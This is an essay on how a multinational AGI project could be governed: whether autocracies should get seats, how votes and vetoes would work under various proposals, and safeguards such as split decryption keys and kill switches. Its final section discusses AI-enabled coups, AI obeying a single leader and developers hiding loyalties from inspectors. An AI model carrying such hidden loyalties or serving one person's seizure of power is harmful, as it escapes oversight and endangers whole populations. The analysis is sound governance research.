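The Afghan republic's diplomats have gained less from their seat than Kyaw Moe Tun has from his. A state that owes the UN two years' contributions loses its vote in the Assembly unless the other members grant an exemption. In 2025 they refused Afghanistan one for the second year running, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses Awaza Political Declaration of Commitment to Landlocked Developing Countries*. The country's representative, Nasir Ahmad Faiq, also did not address the Assembly in September 2026. That was the sixth consecutive year without an Afghan speech, according to Rahmati's *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (2026). Dostyar proposes that the rival sides jointly nominate a delegate, in *How the United Nations Can Turn Afghanistan’s Seat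 Into a Path Forward*.

States can also leave a seat empty, as they did with Cambodia's in the General Assembly in 1997. In October 2025 two delegations claiming to represent Myanmar came to a conference of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and its credentials committee accredited neither.

These precedents are far from a rule against dictators. In the same 2024 report, the committee accepted the delegates of China, Saudi Arabia and North Korea, as well as those of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, where military officers had taken power since 2020. Myanmar and Afghanistan differed because in each case a rival delegate already held the seat and other states were not eager to replace him.

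The UN General Assembly rarely excludes a government that has no rival claimant to its seat, and whether it does depends on politics. In 1974 the Assembly's president ruled that South Africa's delegates could not take part, and a majority upheld him over Western objections. Four years earlier, the UN's legal counsel had advised that rejecting credentials could not exclude a member in this way. In 2009 members voted 23 to 4 against letting Madagascar's leader speak because he had come to power through a coup. About 160 states did not take part in the vote.

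If an AGI board copied rule 29, a general who overthrew a member's government would not automatically inherit its vote. The rule would not affect a ruler who had held the seat from the beginning. It also would not stop an elected president from keeping the vote while he gradually removed every check on his power, because the delegate would lawfully answer to him throughout.

It would also have a drawback that hardly matters in the General Assembly. The ousted government's delegate might agree to inspections of data centres that his government no longer controlled. If the board required unanimity, he could also block a decision on behalf of ministers who no longer governed.

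### When a government's consent counts

Taft's ruling explains why a usurper's signature binds a country in law, but not whether it has any moral force. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate if it has a right to rule, meaning that it is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. They dispute the common view that international institutions get this right from the consent of their member states, arguing that a government cannot pass on authority it lacks. If a government does not represent its people and violates their basic rights, its consent cannot make an institution legitimate for them. A weak state's consent may also mean little if refusing would have been ruinous.

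If a dictator's agreement does not commit his people, then by the same reasoning we cannot treat his refusal as their objection.

Buchanan and Keohane do not think the consent of democracies is sufficient either. A long chain of officials separates voters from an international institution, and agreement among democracies gives people elsewhere no obvious reason to obey. They also reject global democracy as a requirement, because the conditions for it do not exist. Their own standard requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also avoid serious injustices, bring benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and follow its own declared procedures and goals. Finally, outsiders must have enough information to judge it and a real chance to contest its terms. A project without autocracies could meet this standard in principle, but a secret project would struggle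 to meet the last requirement, whoever sat on its board.

In *Democratic Legitimacy and International Institutions* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Christiano defends what he calls fair democratic association, in which states make binding agreements with one another. Each government must represent its people, which requires democracy, and the bargaining between governments must be fair. He prefers this to a global parliament because some peoples have much more at stake than others in global decisions, and because the parties and civic associations that help citizens follow politics are weak beyond the nation.

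His second condition could rule out agreements among democracies. Suppose the country with the most advanced AI offers a poor democracy access to it if the poor country gives up any say over the model spec. The poor country's parliament might accept because refusing would leave the economy hopelessly behind. The bargain would exploit the people's weakness even though their parliament represents them.

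Christiano also limits the right to refuse. In *Climate Change and State Consent* (2015), he argues that when states must cooperate to prevent a grave common harm, a state that stays out owes the others an adequate reason. On an AGI board, any leader who blocked the correction of a dangerous fault without giving a reason, elected or not, would breach this duty.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls is more accommodating to unelected governments. He argues that liberal societies should accept "decent" peoples as equal members of the society of peoples, even if they are not democratic. A decent people secures basic human rights and does not attack others. It also has a system of consultation in which groups can put their case to the government, dissent openly and get a serious reply. Rawls thought that denying such peoples respect would cause bitterness and discourage them from reforming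 themselves.

Rawls's standard excludes even some autocracies that respect most human rights. If such a government gives its people no meaningful part in political decisions, he calls it a "benevolent absolutism" and does not count the society as well ordered. A personalist ruler who consults nobody would be excluded even if he were kind and popular, while a monarchy with an outspoken consultative council might qualify. Rawls's example of a society that meets the standard, Kazanistan, is imaginary, so it is uncertain how many real autocracies would. Liberal critics object that he respects peoples at the expense of the dissenters within them, who never agreed to let a hierarchy speak for them.

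### The case for giving autocracies equal seats

Even a ruler with no right to represent his people may be the only board member with a reason to defend them, and three-quarters of humanity lives in autocracies. The Saudi king would presumably oppose a plan that let the project disarm his country, and most of his subjects would probably be glad he did. Like him, they would also want a good share of the project's income and medicines. German or Japanese ministers may be decent people, but they would not lose votes for neglecting Saudis.

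An unelected ruler represents his subjects tolerably well in disputes with other countries, but very badly when a decision concerns power inside his own, because his interests then conflict with theirs. If the board were deciding whether the AI may help governments monitor their critics, he would be about the worst person to speak for his subjects.

Excluding autocracies would also be hard to reconcile with democratic principles, since an elected German government has no mandate from Egyptians. Britain and France had elected parliaments while they ruled colonies whose inhabitants could not vote for them, and few people now think those parliaments made the empires democratic. Forethought favours a coalition but acknowledges that it would have less legitimacy than a UN-led project. It also expects a coalition to be less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. A small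 coalition would also leave out most of the world's 87 democracies.

Some autocracies also claim the support of their people. When pollsters ask directly, more than 90 percent of Chinese respondents say they support the Communist Party. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested how far fear explains such answers. They used list experiments, in which respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so interviewers don't know who supports the party. For example, one group might see three harmless statements and agree with 1.8 on average, while a second group sees the same three plus one supporting the party and agrees with 2.4. The difference implies that 60 percent support the party.

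With this method, the researchers found support for the Chinese government of between 50 and 70 percent, which they regard as an upper limit because some people may still have been afraid. Many elected governments would be pleased with 50 percent, so it would be wrong to assume that most Chinese people regard their government as an enemy. But approving of a government differs from authorising it, since people who change their minds have no regular way to withdraw their approval. They have also formed their opinion under censorship, and that opinion is little evidence of what they would want from an AGI.

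Together these arguments make a good case for giving autocracies a voice and a reasonable case for giving them a vote, but a much weaker one for giving them a veto over everything. A ruler who resists a plan to disarm his country is protecting his people. But if he blocks a correction that every other member wants, he also exercises power over the people of those countries, who have even less control over him than his own subjects do.

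### Counting people in orders of magnitude

MacAskill and Hadshar accept that a coalition of democracies would leave most people out, but argue that this matters less than it seems. Going from one person in charge to 100 million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. They conclude that avoiding autocracy is far more important than including everybody.

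The arithmetic is correct to within an order of magnitude, depending on the size of the coalition, but it is hard to say what a logarithm of people measures.

| People represented | Orders of magnitude above one person | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Almost none |
| 10 | 1 | Almost none |
| 100 million | 8 | 1.25% |
| 800 million | 8.9 | 10% |
| 8 billion | 9.9 | 100% |

On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase has the same value. This implies that replacing a dictator with a junta of ten would be worth as much as extending representation from 800 million people to all of humanity, which hardly anyone would accept.

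They use the scale because they want decision-makers with many different moral views, so that at least some are thoughtful and the parties can compromise. This diversity probably does have diminishing returns. If one person in 1,000 holds a particular view, the chance that nobody in a random group of 10,000 holds it is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. On this model, nearly all the gain comes long before the group reaches 100 million people, so including the remaining billions would add even less than they suggest.

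However, the citizens of a few rich countries are not a random sample of humanity. If a view is common in Pakistan and rare in Canada, adding ten million more Canadians will do little to represent it. Diversity depends much more on who takes part than on how many do, so no headcount can measure it, even on a logarithmic scale.

Representation also protects people's interests, and for that purpose it seems right to count everyone equally. If the project flooded the labour market or redrew borders, each person harmed would matter as much as any other. By that measure, a coalition representing 800 million people covers a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest dependent on the goodwill of others. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that most beings with moral status would lack representation under either arrangement, because they are future people, animals or digital minds. That is true, but being unable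 to include future people is a poor reason to exclude living people who could be represented.

The comparison also counts only the person in charge for an autocracy, but everyone that person represents for a democracy. If it counted decision-makers in both cases, a board of eight heads of government would be less than one order of magnitude above a dictator. If it counted everyone a government officially represents, Xi Jinping would already stand for 1.4 billion people. Scoring him as one person and an American president as 340 million makes sense only if elections are what make a government representative. Buchanan and Keohane give reasons to believe something like that, but then the argument depends on those reasons and the orders of magnitude add nothing. A reader replying to the note, damc4, doubts that elections would be enough here, because no democracy has ever had officials with a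 chance to seize so much power so fast.

Even without the logarithm, one could still conclude that autocracy would be by far the worst outcome, because one person with permanent control could make mistakes that nobody else could correct. This is a reason to prevent any individual from controlling the project, but an autocrat with one of ten votes under majority rule would not control it.

### The survey of support for strong leaders

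MacAskill and Hadshar add that including everybody might make an authoritarian outcome more likely. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of being governed by a strong leader or the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31 percent.

Their footnote lists only 22 of the 24 countries, omitting the United States and Australia, although both are on their list of likely members. With those two added, the countries match those in the Pew Research Center's 2023 survey, published in *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024). In the median country, 26 percent thought it would be good to have a strong leader who could ignore parliament and the courts, and 15 percent thought the same of military rule. In a country with both those figures, at most 41 percent could have favored at least one of the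 two.

The 64 percent figure is therefore unlikely to describe a typical country and is probably an average weighted by population. India has about two-fifths of the 24 countries' inhabitants, and 67 percent of Indians surveyed approved of a strong leader. Weighting by population would suit a world parliament elected by one person, one vote. On a board with equal seats, India would have one vote, like the Netherlands, so the figures for the median country would be more relevant.

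People can also approve of both a strong leader and elections. Pew asked about each system separately, and in the median country 77 percent called representative democracy good. The survey covered no closed autocracies, so it does not show what people in China or Saudi Arabia would want from a seat, and their rulers could ignore those wishes anyway. The survey is more relevant to countries where voters choose who instructs the delegate. Nearly a third of people in the likely member countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, so the democracies' seats could also come under such rule.

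## Designs for an AGI board, and whether autocracies would accept them

Nobody has set up a joint AGI project, but several people have described how one could work. Their designs differ in who could join, how members would vote and what it would take to block a decision. The designs include much less detail about who inside each country would decide its vote.

### Votes in proportion to investment

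Forethought bases its design on Intelsat, an organisation that built and ran a global network of communications satellites. All nine founders would be democracies. Five already share intelligence with each other, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, would not be a founder, because its absence would make China more likely to join.

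Members would buy shares in the project, and votes would follow the shares:

- The United States would have 52 percent.
- The other eight founders would have 15 percent between them.
- Countries "in good standing" would share 10 percent. These are countries that have not trained powerful models without permission or attacked members.
- Later members, including China if it wished, could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

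Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as changing the limits on the model spec, deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

If every share carries a vote, the nine founders together have 67 percent of the votes, just over two-thirds. Everyone else has 33 percent, just too little to block a major decision. Even if China bought every share on sale and won over every country in good standing, the founders together could still outvote it. But China could then block a major decision with the support of only one founder. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares of just under 2 percent each, any of them would be enough.

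The United States would be the only member with a veto. No major decision could reach two-thirds without its 52 percent, so it would have complete power to prevent action, in Coleman's sense. American law would determine whether one person controlled that veto. Congress controls American consent to new IMF quotas, but not American votes in the General Assembly. Without a statute for the AGI board, a president could use the veto alone.

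Forethought prefers a coalition partly because the median leader of a group of democracies is much less likely to want authoritarian power than a leader picked at random. If each leader has a 20 percent chance of having such aims, as guessed earlier, the chance that at least five of nine have them is only 2 percent. But the American leader, rather than the median leader, decides ordinary matters on this board, so the risk for those decisions is still 20 percent.

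### Shares that carry no votes

Companies and private investors could also buy some of the last 23 percent, but their shares would carry no votes. Every share they bought would therefore increase the weight of the remaining votes, most of which are American.

| Which shares carry votes | United States | Other eight founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% | 15.0% | 33.0% |
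| All except half of the 23 percent | 58.8% | 16.9% | 24.3% |
| All except the whole 23 percent | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |

In the third row, the United States alone has more than two-thirds of the votes. It would pass that threshold once companies held 22 of the 23 percentage points. It might start above the threshold, because nobody would have bought these shares on the first day, and Forethought does not explain whether unsold shares count. The last row applies if countries in good standing receive profits but no votes, which is also unclear. Board seats would go to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, and a country could be in good standing without investing anything.

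The same 1 percent rule could exclude some founders. If the eight divided their 15 percent by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 percent and the Netherlands probably just under 1 percent. Neither would have a representative on the board, though both would count towards the six founders who must consent to a major decision.

That second test would stop the United States from using a two-thirds share of the votes to decide everything, because it would still have to persuade five of the other eight founders. But the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves the test out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States in the third row could change the model spec's constraints, release the weights and amend the treaty without any other member's agreement.

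This is probably a serious oversight, since Forethought wants meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions. Using the 20 percent guess, and assuming that presidents instruct only the American delegate, the chance that the president and at least five of the other eight leaders all have authoritarian aims is about 0.2 percent. Under the treaty draft, only the president's aims matter, so the risk is 20 percent, about 100 times as high.

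Intelsat had a better rule. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, report that the United States began with about 60 percent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. The extra votes had to come from other members, so the United States could never have met the requirement alone, no matter how many shares lacked votes. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

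Intelsat's early arrangements were also temporary. Members later renegotiated them, capping the American vote at 40 percent and creating an assembly in which each country had one vote. Forethought similarly wants permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But the United States could lose some control over satellites without serious harm. A country that dominated a project with superhuman AI might see little reason to accept a smaller share, and the other members might have no way to make it do so.

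Forethought chose 52 percent because it doubts that the United States would accept less. The forum version of *My favourite version of an international AGI project* acknowledges in a footnote that this arrangement underrepresents most of the world's people. This arrangement may still be the best feasible option if no project could succeed without the United States.

### One laboratory, two governments

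Other designs would give China an equal place from the start. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that an AI race is dangerous for both countries, because whichever fell behind might attack before the other's lead became permanent, and that both would be safer if they obtained the technology together. A promise to share models would not be credible, since either country could develop a better one in secret. Goldstein and Salib would therefore merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and have both governments put their AI investments into the joint laboratory. As long as it was the best in the world, neither country would fear that the other had a better model.

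The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values. Each country would get about half of the computing power for running the models.

The proposal includes no board, voting rule or procedure for settling disagreements. Separate versions would make some of these unnecessary, because neither government would need the other's consent for its own model spec. Xi Jinping could not veto a correction to the American version. But no American vote could stop him from making the Chinese version obey him personally, and China could not stop an American president from doing the same with the American version.

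The two governments would still have to agree on what to train, how to test it and when to pause. Suppose they had equal control. If each new training run needed both governments' approval, either could block progress. If training continued until both agreed to stop, either could block a pause. Goldstein and Salib hope that a joint laboratory would manage the risk of losing control of AI more responsibly than two rivals would. Whether it did would depend heavily on which of these defaults it adopted.

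### Shareholders in place of member states

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. Bostrom thinks existing property law may prove more robust than a new international body, and that governments could adopt the model much sooner because private AI companies already exist. He compares the model with realistic alternatives and calls it very imperfect.

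A state would have no seat as such, but it could buy shares, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund, up to a possible limit of 20 percent per country. A ruler who controls his country's fund could direct its votes, just as he would instruct a delegate.

The limit on shares would not necessarily limit votes. Bostrom gives the example of three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, the 10 third-class shares would carry 10,000 of the 11,800 votes.

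A Gulf monarchy with 200 shares of the first class would own 20 percent of the company, the maximum allowed, but would have only 1.7 percent of the votes. The ten shares of the third class would have 85 percent, so whoever received them would control the company. Bostrom suggests reserving the stronger classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and perhaps giving the strongest to "key parties" as founder shares.

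This also weakens his argument that open investment is fairer than an American government project. He compares the two by Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96, because 4.2 percent of the world's people would own all of it, while world stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But these scores measure only ownership, and control can be far more concentrated than ownership when some shares carry 1,000 votes.

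The host government would have its own veto, since it could forbid the company to deploy a product. In the United States, a president can also use an executive order under the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose their capabilities and put government orders first. Bostrom sees an advantage in having two centres of power, the company and the government, each able to check the other. Foreign shareholders could vote in the company but would have only diplomatic influence over the government.

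Bostrom also wants political and economic elites to invest personally, so that they have a reason to oppose any seizure of the company. In selectorate theory, their dividends would be private goods. A ruler could choose which of his supporters could invest, and use the profits to keep them loyal.

In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further than any of these proposals by suggesting a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Their abstract describes member states supporting it collectively and sharing the benefits equitably, but gives no voting rule. The rule would be especially important under such a monopoly, because a government that lost a vote could not turn to another developer.

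| Design | Members | Votes | Who could block a major decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine democracies, then other countries | By investment | The United States |
| Joint US-China laboratory | The United States and China | Not specified | Probably either government |
| Open global investment | Shareholders in many countries | By number and class of shares | The host government, and perhaps holders of special shares |
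| Multinational AGI Consortium | States that ban rival projects | Not specified in the abstract | Unknown |

### Taking a veto away from one person

Majority voting is the most direct way to remove a dictator's veto, but it also makes the project easier for a few leaders to capture. A double majority, such as Forethought's two tests, reduces that danger by requiring two kinds of support. It prevents a rich member from passing a decision with its money alone, or many small members from passing one against the main investors.

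However, the second test creates a new blocking minority, because four of Forethought's nine founders could stop a major decision even with only 7.5 percent of the votes. This is safe enough while all the founders are democracies. But if four were autocracies, their rulers could together block every correction to the model spec (three could not), so the choice of founders matters more than the sale of shares.

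Intelsat's early rules suggest another remedy, a veto that weakens with time. For decisions about budgets, contracts and launches, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it permanently. A similar rule on an AGI board might let a ruler delay a correction for two months. That would give him time to explain a real problem, but two months could be far too long in an emergency.

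A treaty could also require each delegate to have parliamentary approval before voting yes, like the Bundestag mandate in Germany. This would restrain elected leaders who wanted to vote yes, but a ruler could still vote no without his parliament's approval. The treaty could instead cancel a veto unless the member's parliament confirmed it in a public vote within 30 days. An elected leader would then have to defend his refusal, but a dictator's parliament would quickly confirm the veto.

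Members who serve in a personal capacity, like the experts on the UN's AI panel, would take no instructions from their governments. To keep them independent, the board would have to protect them from recall and probably choose them itself, though a ruler could still threaten an expert's career or family at home. If the board required unanimity, each expert would have a personal veto that no government, parliament or electorate could overrule. Independent members therefore make more sense under majority voting.

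### Keys and switches

Some safeguards would work whatever the board decided. Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights and splitting the key among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to decrypt them. It suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to split the key.

The simplest version requires two people. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one point on the line. A single point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret. To require six people, the designer uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

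Because unlocking the weights would take six of the nine parts, any four founders could keep them locked by refusing to contribute. The United States could not unlock them alone, even with 67.5 percent of the votes, which would partly make up for the test that the treaty draft omits. The protection is weaker once the model is in use, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them, and half of the project's computing power would be on American territory.

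Forethought would also put kill switches in the data centres and give the leadership of every founding member access to them. If one leader could use a switch alone, nine people could each stop the AI without a board vote. A German chancellor could do so without asking the Bundestag, because its mandate would cover only Germany's vote on the board.

According to the forum version, the United States would probably not accept such switches. It suggests letting each founder own some of the chips and destroy its own if the others broke the agreement. If half the chips were American and the other eight founders owned equal shares of the rest, each of those eight could destroy about 6 percent. A single leader could then slow the project somewhat but not stop it.

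Bostrom proposes a more flexible switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while they received enough messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, six countries would have to stop sending them to cause a shutdown, so no ruler could cause one alone.

All of these arrangements still depend on who holds the key inside each country. A democracy could split its key between the head of government and the speaker of parliament, so that neither could use it alone. If a dictatorship adopted the same split, the dictator could still order the speaker to hand over the other half.

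### Whether autocracies would accept majority voting

A rule that takes away rulers' vetoes will not help if they refuse to join. Several large studies have found that organisations with mainly autocratic members have much the same voting rules as others, although autocrats might be expected to insist on unanimity because they have more to fear from decisions they cannot control.

Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) offer an explanation in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*. Their study covers 40 organisations from 1950 to 2019 and divides them into two kinds. General-purpose organisations, such as the European Union and the African Union, can take up almost any problem their members have. Task-specific ones, such as the World Health Organization and NATO, have a fixed objective.

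For each organisation, Tallberg and Vikberg tracked its members' average score for electoral democracy and an index of how far members share authority through majority decisions, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared each organisation with itself at other times and allowed three years for a change in membership or regimes to affect the rules.

In the 17 general-purpose organisations, a 0.1 rise in the democracy score was associated with a 0.05 rise in the majority-voting index, roughly the difference between requiring unanimity and requiring a supermajority to both draft and approve a budget. The relationship was not significant in the 23 task-specific organisations.

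They attribute the difference to what rulers fear. When an organisation's purpose is open-ended, a majority can lead it into areas that may threaten an autocrat's hold on power, such as human rights. A fixed purpose makes this much less likely, so an autocrat can accept majority voting for the same practical reasons as a democracy.

The difference between the two kinds of organisation appeared in nearly all of Tallberg and Vikberg's 62 alternative models, most consistently for majority voting. A few models also showed a relationship in task-specific organisations, for example when the researchers used the share of members that were democracies instead of the average score. The study cannot prove that democracy caused the changes, because members may have become more democratic and more willing to cooperate for a common reason, such as the end of the Cold War.

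An AGI project is hard to classify. It has features of a general-purpose organisation, although building one technology sounds like a fixed task, like NATO's. Forethought's draft treaty defines "beneficial" AGI as helping people reason better, protecting individual rights and helping people live longer and happier lives, which could cover almost any policy. The project's small, selective membership is also more typical of general-purpose organisations. An autocrat would have good reason to treat it as one, since a vote on the model spec could affect how he polices, taxes and informs his own population.

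If so, admitting autocracies would create pressure for more vetoes. Suppose nine democracies with an average score of 0.85 admit two autocracies that score 0.05. The average falls to 0.70, and Tallberg and Vikberg's estimate implies a drop of about 0.07 in the majority-voting index. The estimate is only a rough guide because it comes from gradual changes in existing organisations, while an AGI project's founders would negotiate the rules before anyone joined.

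### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Autocracies will sometimes accept majority voting on AI, as a recent example shows. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Wang Yi signed for China and an official from the president's executive office signed for Russia.

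Eight more states had joined by August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The 37 members include Iran, Cuba, Belarus and Vietnam, but also democracies such as Brazil and South Africa. Myanmar is also a member, presumably represented by the military-backed government whose delegate the United Nations has not accepted.

WAICO's members make decisions in a council, where two-thirds of them must be present and they first try to reach consensus (Magliveras, 2026). If every effort fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide. No member has a veto, not even China, which proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters.

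With 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would be enough to pass a decision. (Magliveras says 13, but that is slightly less than two-thirds of 20.) With 37 members, the minimum attendance is 25, so 17 votes could be enough, which is fewer than half of all members. Thirteen of the 37 could also block all of the council's decisions by staying away.

This is evidence against the idea that autocracies always demand vetoes, but WAICO would do little that could threaten a ruler. Its priorities are training, technical cooperation, matching suppliers with users and supporting the United Nations. It will not build AGI or decide whom an AI obeys. SESEC also notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and asks whether they will end up adopting standards led by China. China risks little by accepting an equal vote in an organisation that has no control over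 Chinese AI systems, and would probably be much more cautious about a board that had such control.

### What each design would ask of China

Under Forethought's design, China would be asked to stop training frontier models outside the project. In return, it would get at most 23 percent of the shares, part of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips, but no founder's vote. If it refused and kept training, the members would exclude it from AI-related trade. Forethought hopes that countries would accept terms they now find unthinkable if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power.

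The precedents are discouraging. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and kept its own bomb programme. In 1971 it launched its own satellite system, Intersputnik, rather than depend on Intelsat. Intersputnik remained small, but a Chinese AGI programme might not. Smaller autocracies have less choice. A Gulf monarchy with money and no frontier laboratory might gladly buy a 5 percent share, and its votes would sometimes be valuable. If the United States and five smaller founders with equal shares supported a major decision, they would have about 61 percent and need at least 5 more points from other members.

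Goldstein and Salib's laboratory should be easier for China to accept, because China would have equal access, equal computing power and its own version of the model. The same terms would make it harder for Washington to accept. Bostrom thinks China might prefer an intergovernmental project to investing in an American company, but he thinks it very unlikely that both powers would close their own programmes for any joint project. Across these designs, the terms most attractive to an autocratic great power are those that leave it the most control.

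### An AI that obeys one person

AGI could also change how many people share control of a seat. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these groups can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. If AI systems could do all this work and obeyed only one person, that person would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

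In selectorate theory, this would shrink the winning coalition to almost no one but the leader. With no supporters to reward, he could keep everything and would provide clean water or a safe model spec only if he wanted to.

The change would also affect party regimes and democracies. A politburo can depose its leader only if soldiers and officials obey the politburo. A parliament that dismisses a head of government, or a court that rules against one, also relies on people to enforce its decision. If the security forces were AI systems loyal to the leader, these institutions could not enforce their decisions, and a board seat controlled by several institutions would no longer differ from one controlled by a single leader.

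Elected leaders might not have to tell many people what they were doing. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

A ruler's supporters therefore have a strong interest in preventing such an AI. Members of a politburo might welcome an international ban that they could not safely propose at home. A personalist ruler would be more tempted to resist one, though he might accept it if he feared that a rival, or the head of his own security service, would get a loyal AI first.

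Forethought's draft treaty includes such a ban. The constraints on the model spec should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, but the wording would not clearly rule out loyalty to a small group, such as a junta or an alliance of three leaders. Inspectors would also have to detect loyalties that developers had hidden, and no treaty could control copies of the model after someone stole or released the weights.

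The ban would also be only as secure as the rule for changing it. A president who wanted to remove it would need the consent of five other founders under the founders' test, but could remove it alone under the treaty draft if he or she controlled 67.5 percent of the votes.
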